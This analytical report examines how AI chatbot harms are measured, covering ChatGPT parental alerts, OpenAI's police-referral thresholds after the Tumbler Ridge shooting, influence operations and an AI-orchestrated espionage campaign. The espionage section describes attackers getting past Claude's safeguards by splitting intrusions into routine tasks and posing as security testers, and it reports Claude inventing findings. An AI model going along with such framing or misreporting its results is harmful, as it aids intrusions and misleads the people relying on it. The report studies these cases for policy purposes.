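For the main test of alerts, the testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each one to a parent's account before the first message. They posed as four fictional teenagers, one suicidal, one self-harming and two with eating disorders. Conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and each contained explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert.

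Four alerts did arrive during the wider study, all on accounts the testers had used for weeks. Child psychiatrists had decided beforehand which prompts called for crisis help.

| Accounts | Prompts that called for crisis help | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen new ones | Explicit disclosures in every conversation | None |
| One in use before the launch | 541 of 990 | Two, after three hours and three days |
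| One in use after the launch | 251 of 450 | Two, within an hour |

Four alerts for 792 crisis prompts is a rate of about 0.5%, but that rate means little because one alert can cover a whole evening's messages. Counting accounts is also misleading, because both of the older accounts produced alerts and the success rate would be 100% even though one alert came three days late. Parents need an alert to arrive in time for each crisis, and neither calculation measures that.

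Common Sense Media concludes that the alerts seem to depend on accumulated history rather than on how serious a disclosure is. If so, a girl who had used ChatGPT for homework for a year and then disclosed a suicidal plan for the first time might be no better protected than someone with a new account.

OpenAI disputes the test. It told the reviewers that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and a spokesperson said most of the tests had probably ended before then. Common Sense Media checked and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, but neither group had triggered any alerts.

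The shorter-linked accounts reveal little about how the system judges a conversation, though they show that a parent who has just linked an account isn't yet protected. The evidence for the history explanation comes from the other accounts, and it is weaker than it looks because the older accounts differed from the new ones in more than their history. They had been linked for much longer and had sent far more crisis prompts, and the testers used paid accounts for at least some of that work. OpenAI also didn't switch on alerts for eating disorders until 10 September, so earlier conversations about eating disorders could not have triggered an alert for them. A better test would take accounts with weeks of ordinary homework questions, all linked for the same length of time, and add one explicit disclosure to each.

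### Eight weeks or one conversation

Long exposure is not always more dangerous than short exposure, even if some harms build up over time. In a large experiment on political persuasion, short exposure had the greater effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second had an ordinary chatbot. The third had the ordinary chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation.

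Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Ranking risk by length of exposure would have wrongly put the eight weeks of covert persuasion above the single conversation.

The chatbot argued about the policy only when it came up naturally, so someone who used the chatbot for eight weeks, mostly for help with spreadsheets, may have seen the argument once or never. The number of messages about the policy would be a better measure of exposure than the number of weeks.

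The effect of a single conversation also fades. Three other experiments measured how much remained. The last column applies each result to the 21 points, but this is only a rough guide because the topics and chatbots differed.

| Experiment | When researchers asked again | Share of the effect left | Of 21 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) | After five weeks | 57% | 12 |
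| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) | After one month | 36–42% | 8–9 |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) | Months later, in September 2026 | 14% | 3 |

Even the lowest of these estimates is above the 1 point from eight weeks of covert persuasion.

The comparison changes again if the unit is the whole population of users. Velez and colleagues think survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because every participant has to have a political argument, whereas a chatbot can't force anyone into one. If only one user in 21 ever had such a conversation, the average shift across all users would be 1 point, the same as if everyone had used the covert chatbot.

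The experiment doesn't show whether long use makes emotional reliance or delusions worse. Its chatbot argued against what people believed, whereas a chatbot that reinforces a delusion agrees with the user. The result is also an average, and the harms in OpenAI's figures affect a very small share of users. At 0.07% of users, about two of the 3,160 participants would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and even a severe effect on both would hardly change the average.

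## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: one person, two accounts

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for breaking its rules on violence but had not told the police. She then opened a second account, which the company discovered only after the attack.

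### The first account

Two weeks after the attack, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy described how the company had handled the account in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to police. OpenAI decided that she had broken the rules and closed the account, but it did not refer the case because it had not seen "credible and imminent planning".

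Employees disagreed about that decision. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a McGill University policy brief by Owen and Hayes (2026), reports that the system flagged her conversations several times that month and that company leaders decided against a referral after staff had debated one. About a dozen employees reviewed the account, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, the law firm Edelson's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. People suing OpenAI claim that two reviewers considered her a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to McIntyre (2026) in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*.

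The unit changed at each step:

| Step | Unit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | Conversations about gun violence | Reviewers examined the account |
| Ban | One account | She opened another |
| Referral test | A plan for an attack | OpenAI saw none that was credible and imminent |
| Attack | A person | Eight people died |

OpenAI's published rule had allowed a referral for "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", quoted in CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. The attack came more than seven months after the ban, so OpenAI may have been right that nothing was imminent in June. But a person can be dangerous long before she has a target or a date, and a rule that requires a plan won't allow a referral until then. Hindsight also makes the decision look easier than it was, because other users may have written similar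 things and never hurt anyone. Outsiders can't compare her conversations with theirs.

### The second account

OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who came back, but it missed her. The company found her second account after police released her name, and then shared it with them. O'Leary's letter doesn't say when the shooter opened that account, or whether the automated system ever flagged anything on it.

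The June ban closed the one violating account that had been found, but she was still using ChatGPT. The ban would therefore be recorded as a success in a count of accounts and a failure in a count of people.

The ban also made the referral test less useful. A test for imminent violence has to be applied repeatedly, because a user with no plan in June may have one in January. Once OpenAI had closed the first account, it had nothing new to read there, and anyone who reviewed the second account without linking it to the first would have lacked the earlier history. A provider that bans a worrying user and tells nobody may therefore know less about that person afterward.

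Providers can try to link accounts through a phone number, a payment card or a device, but banning every account used on a school library's computer could cut off hundreds of pupils. OpenAI's post *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes bans on a user's other accounts and steps to stop the user from opening new ones. OpenAI also lets people appeal.

Some safeguards don't depend on recognising a returning user. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device the shooter had made and later advised her on improving it, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). If that report is correct, a filter that checks each reply separately could have blocked the advice, whichever account she used.

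### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary writes that OpenAI revised its referral criteria several months before her letter, with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. Reviewers can now refer a user who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, if they see a risk of imminent violence. She says OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under these criteria if it discovered the account today.

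If OpenAI revised its criteria "several months" before late February, it did so before the attack. The letter does not mention OpenAI re-reviewing accounts it had banned under the old criteria. If it did not, OpenAI had a rule that would have led it to report her, but applied it only to new cases.

The April post still describes the threshold as an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. The revision therefore relaxed the requirements for evidence but still requires the danger to be imminent. Whether the revised threshold would catch someone seven months before an attack depends on how reviewers interpret "imminent". They are supposed to consider the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, not just the flagged text.

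OpenAI also promised the Canadian government a direct contact for police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence.

OpenAI announced further measures on 30 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. It will also be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after ChatGPT has ended several of its chats. The checks will cover several conversations, and the response can apply to the next reply, the current chat or the account. OpenAI hasn't defined the warning signs, and a banned user who opens a new account would presumably start with none on record.

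Another of the October measures avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a user's past activity. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. Opening a new account won't get around that limit, but the limit also applies to historians and to teachers planning lessons.

### More than 200 referrals

In the same post, OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and no breakdown by country or outcome. Without earlier figures, readers can't tell whether referrals rose. Any increase could be due to looser criteria, better detection or more users.

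OpenAI told police about both of Van Rootselaar's accounts after the attack, which could count as one referral or two.

Two hundred referrals among more than a billion weekly users is about one for every five million users. This rate depends on how many cases the software flags and how strictly reviewers apply the test, so it isn't an estimate of how many users are dangerous.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, so in urgent cases OpenAI now seems to contact the police far more often than they contact it. In the same six months, it sent 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports. That is about 63,000 a quarter, or roughly 300 times the number of police referrals for violence. A moderator can often recognise an image of abuse from the file alone, while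 a referral for violence involves predicting what someone will do, so the gap doesn't show that one crime is 300 times as common as the other.

One case OpenAI cites as a success shows why it matters which text police receive. Rijo describes a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of discussing, over two months, plans to kill his young son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his queries, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators lacked the full exchanges they needed to assess his messages.

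OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and then an update every six months. It hasn't said which numbers the report will contain.

### A million false alarms

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, of whom 1,000 will carry out an attack in the coming year, and a detector flags 90% of the future attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 attackers and about a million harmless people. If the provider sent every flag to the police, they would have to investigate about 1,100 people for each attacker they found.

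The 0.1% here is the share of harmless users flagged in a year. If it were the share of harmless conversations flagged, and each user had 100 conversations a year with independent errors, about 95 million harmless users would get at least one false flag.

Human review can remove most false alarms before anyone calls the police. At ten minutes per case, reviewing a million flags would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 100 full-time reviewers. Suppose the reviewers keep the flags on 90% of the attackers and 1% of the harmless people. The provider then applies one of two referral tests. Under the broad test, it refers 80% of the remaining attackers and 10% of the remaining harmless people. Under the narrow test, which requires signs of a specific plan, it refers 30% and 1% of those groups.

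| Stage | Attackers | Harmless people | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
| Automated flag | 900 | 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| After human review | 810 | 10,000 | 7.5% |
| Referred under the broad test | 648 | 1,000 | 39% |
| Referred under the narrow test | 243 | 100 | 71% |

Under the narrow test, most referrals are correct, but the provider fails to report 757 of the 1,000 attackers. With the broad test, it reports 405 more attackers and 900 more harmless people. If police could prevent one in ten of the attacks they were warned about, the extra referrals would let them prevent about 40 more.

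Many people would accept that exchange, but it depends on the reviewers being very accurate. If they wrongly kept 10% of the harmless people instead of 1%, they would report 10,000 harmless people under the broad test and 1,000 under the narrow one. Finding the same 405 extra attackers would then mean 9,000 more mistaken referrals. Real results could easily be worse than the table, because the harmless people who remain after review are the ones who most resemble attackers. Some attackers also never mention violence to a chatbot, so a 90% detection rate is optimistic.

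Requiring the attack to be imminent makes the target group even smaller. If the 1,000 attacks were spread evenly over the year, only about 83 attackers would be within a month of acting at any given time. The provider could catch the others later only if it could still see what they wrote.

To judge OpenAI's threshold, outsiders would need the number of users at each stage and an estimate of how many referrals the police found credible. A total of 200 on its own could come from a careful threshold or from one that misses most attackers.

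### Arguments over a lower threshold

The case for referring people earlier rests partly on what the police already know. CP24 reports that police had dealt with Van Rootselaar several times before the attack, and that she had been apprehended under the Mental Health Act more than once. A report from OpenAI about her conversations, even one too vague to justify action alone, might have meant more to officers who knew this history. It might also have changed nothing, since their earlier contact with her had not prevented the attack.

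A mistaken referral can do serious harm. Armed officers may arrive at the home of someone who was writing a thriller or venting about a former boss, and the visit may leave a police record. The danger is greater in countries where the police abuse their powers. Privacy is also a concern for people who are never reported, because the software has to examine a billion users' conversations to look for 1,000 attackers. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* describes this as a balance between public safety and protection from surveillance by companies and governments.

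A lower threshold could also discourage people from seeking help. A man frightened by his own thoughts of hurting his family might tell a chatbot because he feels he can't tell anyone else. If he expects a visit from the police, he may write nothing, and then the chatbot can't direct him to a doctor or a helpline. This effect is hard to measure because people who stay silent leave no messages to count.

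Providers also have options between a ban and a call to the police. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account for violating its rules on violence. A mistaken alert to a parent would usually do less damage than a mistaken police visit, so the threshold for alerting parents can be lower. But an alert helps only if a parent has linked the account and responds.

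The arithmetic supports lowering the reporting threshold for cases that people have reviewed much better than it supports automatic reports. The million false alarms are a strong argument against sending every flag to the police. They are a much weaker argument against reporting this account, because in June 2025 OpenAI's staff had already narrowed hundreds of millions of users down to one account that some of them found alarming.

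### The lawsuits and the Canadian bill

By 19 November 2026, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting, according to McIntyre. Victims' families, survivors, the school district and the government of British Columbia argue that OpenAI should have warned the police. The company has asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all the lawsuits, arguing that it had no duty to warn and that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games.

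Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, relies on a California ruling that psychotherapists must protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. The comparison is weak for most users, because a therapist knows a few dozen patients and nobody at OpenAI reads most conversations. It is stronger for an account that several employees have read and discussed.

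On 3 December, the judge ordered that Van Rootselaar's chat logs be released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. According to the Canadian Press, the judge said a "central issue" in the cases is how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor struggling with her mental health. The court may therefore have to judge the chatbot's replies as well as the company's decision not to report the user.

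Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026 (Torys, *Bill C-34*, 2026). It would require companies to report their criteria and processes for notifying police about users who may harm others (JURIST, *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots*, 2026). This requirement would make companies' thresholds easier to compare but wouldn't set one.

In Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026), British Columbia's attorney general objects that the bill doesn't require AI companies to report violent content to the police. In September, she also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). A duty to report violent content would make the message the unit, and in the example above the number of reports to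 police could be closer to the million flags than to the few hundred referrals. A duty to report people whom reviewers consider dangerous would produce far fewer reports, but the company would still decide who is dangerous.

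## Influence and hacking operations

An influence operation tries to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. It may need staff, websites and dozens of social media accounts, and a chatbot may write only a small part of what the public sees. In 2026, OpenAI reported two Russian operations that used ChatGPT very differently, and the one that used it mostly for office paperwork spread further.

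### Two Russian operations

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (25 August 2026) describes a campaign to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. People in Russia had ChatGPT write social media posts, mostly in English, promoting the institute's articles, and told it to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. They also used it to reply to real users on Substack and to design logos for a dozen Telegram channels.

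ChatGPT did not write the articles. OpenAI checked 36 and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. One article on migration carried the name of an Australian professor of food science. The institute published an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. The social media posts typically got few views, though the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

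OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, dated 8 October, calls the second operation "Dark Clark". It targeted several Latin American countries, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026) describes how the operators used an invented woman, Mia Clark, to hire and pay researchers for a "Social Research Center". OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the center, many with original research. The staff apparently didn't know they were working for a Russian group, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

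The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it. The exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) adds that some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

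In one episode, the operators told their superior that they had posed as education officials in Lima and emailed schools instructions to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some of which included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

OpenAI rated the Burke Institute operation at the lower end of Category 3 and Dark Clark as Category 5, the highest level of any operation it had disrupted.

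### The Breakout Scale

The categories come from a scale that the Brookings Institution published in 2020. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, sorts influence operations by how far they travel:

| Category | What the operation has reached |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
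| 4 | Mainstream media that amplify it |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people who amplify it |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

An operation's category depends on the furthest point it has reached, so one politician who repeats a false story can move it from Category 3 to Category 5, even if the operators do nothing more.

Ben Nimmo wanted researchers to be able to compare influence operations as soon as they found them, using evidence that others could check. The text of a post doesn't show whether anyone believed it or even saw it. Measuring changes in people's behaviour would be better, but Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) presents the scale as a way to gauge impact without such measurements. The scale mostly measures spread as a substitute for effect.

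The volume of text is a poor guide to an influence operation's impact. *Cheap Tricks*, a report by the network analysis company Graphika, found that some AI-enabled operations mass-produce low-quality content and get minimal engagement. OpenAI put one operation in Category 1 because it stayed on a single platform and most of its posts drew little or no observable reaction.

The rating also depends on what counts as one operation. OpenAI's October report covered an Iranian group that placed almost 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists and also produced batches of social media comments. OpenAI rated the articles as Category 4 and the comments as Category 2. As a single operation, they would be Category 4, because the rating reflects the furthest point that any part of the operation reached. The categories are ranks, so averaging them to get 3 would be meaningless.

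Dark Clark's rating is debatable. The Polish politician's reaction fits Category 5. If schools in Lima held the events, that would arguably be a concrete action, which is Category 6. But the evidence that they did comes from the operators' reports to their superior, and OpenAI found that those reports sometimes took credit for events the operators had no part in.

An operation's apparent connections can also raise its rating. OpenAI (2025) revisited an operation it had rated Category 3 a year earlier, largely because of apparent "information partnerships". By August 2025, the operation's main X account had 172 followers, and no post appeared to have more than four retweets. Its YouTube channel had about 255,000 views, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reshared or cited the videos.

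The scale works worst for operations that don't want a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* gives the example of a commercial service, reported by Anthropic in April 2025, that used fake personas to promote clients' political views. Anthropic said that measures of such operations should cover relationship building as well as viral spread. An operator who befriended three members of a town council might stay in Category 1 until somebody traced a vote to those friendships. In a case involving an account called Focus Lens News, OpenAI had too little evidence to rate the covert work, so it rated only the public posts, which it placed at the low end of Category 2.

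### Counting messages instead

OpenAI hasn't published how many messages either Russian group sent. In this table, the message counts are invented and the categories are real:

| | Burke Institute | Dark Clark |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to ChatGPT | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Messages that asked for campaign content | 1,600 | 200 |
| Share | 80% | 10% |
| OpenAI's category | Low 3 | 5 |

The Burke Institute operation would look eight times as serious as Dark Clark if moderators counted only harmful messages, but equally serious if they counted every message from the banned accounts. Neither result matches the ranking by how far each operation spread.

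The choice also affects how a company would respond. A filter that blocked every request for campaign content would have stopped most of the first group's use of ChatGPT, but only a tenth of the second's. It would not have blocked a request such as "Turn these notes into a monthly report for my director," which is ordinary office work. No filter on ChatGPT could have stopped the center's staff from writing articles themselves.

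The paperwork was still valuable to investigators. Dark Clark's internal reports described the research center and the emails to schools, which OpenAI could not have learned about from a few propaganda posts. In an earlier case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), one user's status reports pointed to an effort with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, though counting ChatGPT accounts would have shown only one offender.

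### An espionage campaign

Hacking raises the same problem. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

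| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Groups | 1 |
| Organisations targeted | About 30 |
| Confirmed break-ins | A handful |
| Requests at peak activity | Thousands |

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but doesn't show a calculation. The share depends on what counts as work. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so the person did roughly 1% to 14% of the work by time. But people chose all the targets and gave every approval to move from exploring a network to attacking it.

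Counting harmful replies would also be misleading. Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, for instance by reporting login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check everything it told them. A moderator might label an invented password as harmful output, although it only wasted the attackers' time.

The attackers' software divided each intrusion into small technical tasks, as in the experiments on split tasks, and kept track of how they fitted together. Each request therefore looked routine on its own. The operators also claimed to work for legitimate security firms. Companies hire such firms to attack their systems and find weaknesses, so even a full conversation might look like an honest test. An honest test requires the target's consent, and Claude had only the operators' word for that. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually led to detection.

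Outsiders have little evidence to examine because the report doesn't name the victims or include the technical traces, such as internet addresses or malicious files, that security firms often publish so that others can look for them on their own networks. Security researchers criticised this omission when the report came out, and some doubted that the AI had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed. Anthropic notified affected organisations and the authorities, who may be able to check more, but the public has to trust the company on both the degree of automation and the link to China.

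### Joining accounts into one campaign

Investigators need evidence that connects a group of accounts before they can call it a campaign. Shared infrastructure can be strong evidence when strangers are unlikely to share it, as with an email address. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had also reportedly sent phishing messages. A shared VPN server, which hides a user's location, is much weaker evidence because thousands of unrelated people may use it.

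Timing is usually weaker evidence that accounts are connected. Accounts that are all inactive on the same public holiday may be run from one office, or their users may only live in the same country. Timing can still show how somebody is working. For example, Anthropic treated several operations per second as proof that software was sending the requests.

Content can connect a private account to a public one. OpenAI found posts on five platforms that the Burke Institute operators had generated with ChatGPT, and the logos connected one operator to a dozen Telegram channels. Language can also suggest a text's origin. An article on the institute's site referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", and "svetofor" means traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages. This suggests that the article was translated from a Slavic language, but it doesn't identify the author or their employer.

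Dark Clark shows how uncertain it can be which organisation is behind a campaign. Its operators claimed credit for activities that others had already linked to Politology, a Russian network with roots in the organisation of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin. These included a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. The operators also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology. This could mean that they worked for it, or that they were taking credit for a rival's work, as they had with other events. OpenAI couldn't determine whether the same organisation was behind both Dark Clark and Politology.

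Other companies and outside researchers can supply what one provider's records lack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes how Anthropic's reporting helped OpenAI link two operations to one actor. Such a link reduces the number of actors by one without changing the number of operations. Lautman describes a July 2026 investigation that found invoices showing Politology had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude. Neither company could have learned from its own chat logs what the group asked the other's model.

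Readers can check the public part of many of these claims, for example by comparing the Burke Institute's articles with the originals. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, the institute listed at least three of the council's current or former experts as affiliates, and none of them had heard of it. Fortune (2026) also found a listed author who didn't know about the site, and reported the institute's denial. For the Iranian operation, OpenAI published screenshots in which Instagram's data placed one of the invented journalists in Iran. That account now appears to be suspended, so readers can no longer repeat the check.

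The private evidence is harder to check. OpenAI holds the prompts, sign-up details and connection records, which are the main evidence that people in Russia promoted the institute. A reader can therefore confirm that the institute misused experts' names, but not who ran it. Even OpenAI can't say how the operators in Russia were connected to a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences.

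### What a count of campaigns can tell a policymaker

OpenAI says it has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. If its judgments are right, at least that many operations used its models. Nobody knows how many operations there were in total, so it is unclear what share of them these 30 represent.

OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and may favour those it could document well. It also can't see operations that use only other companies' models. Trend Micro, a security company, described a man who automated an influence operation by having Google's Gemini play a patriotic American veteran. OpenAI's total would include that operation only if he had also used ChatGPT and OpenAI had noticed.

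An independent list of operations could help estimate how many OpenAI misses. Suppose outside researchers found 20 operations that used ChatGPT, and six of them were among OpenAI's 30. OpenAI would have caught 30% of the researchers' cases. If it caught the same share of all cases, there would be about 100 in total, and roughly 56 that neither side had found. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and seeing how many turn up in a second catch.

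The method requires the two lists to be independent, but investigators share tips, which makes the lists overlap more and the estimated total too low. The best-hidden operations would probably be missing from both lists, which lowers the estimate further. Even so, a rough estimate would be more useful to a minister than the number 30.

Changes in the count are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's November 2025 report studied a single case involving one group. Its September 2026 misuse report covered many cases, and a malware catalogue's entry for it lists labels for 37 groups. Because the reports differ in scope, the counts do not show whether misuse grew.

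The cases are more useful as evidence of how operations work. OpenAI concludes from its 30 cases that an operation usually spreads further if it gets its material into genuine news outlets than if it depends on fake accounts. A government might reasonably respond by helping small news sites check unfamiliar contributors. But the conclusion is partly true by definition if OpenAI measures reach on the Breakout Scale, where amplification by mainstream media is enough for Category 4. Figures for readers or views would be a better test.

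The count also doesn't show how much harm AI added. OpenAI observed that the two operations in its October report closely resembled complex ones from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier. Dark Clark's operators might have written the same reports by hand and fooled the same newspapers. To estimate the added harm, a policymaker would need to know what similar groups achieve without a chatbot.

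An operation described as "disrupted" may still be able to publish. OpenAI could ban the ChatGPT accounts behind the Burke Institute posts, but it could not close the institute's website or its Telegram channels. The Iranian group's earliest known article appeared in July 2025 and its latest in October 2026, so it had been placing articles for about 15 months when OpenAI announced the bans. A report that listed how long each operation had run before the ban, and whether it resumed afterward, would show whether enforcement was getting faster and whether its effects lasted.
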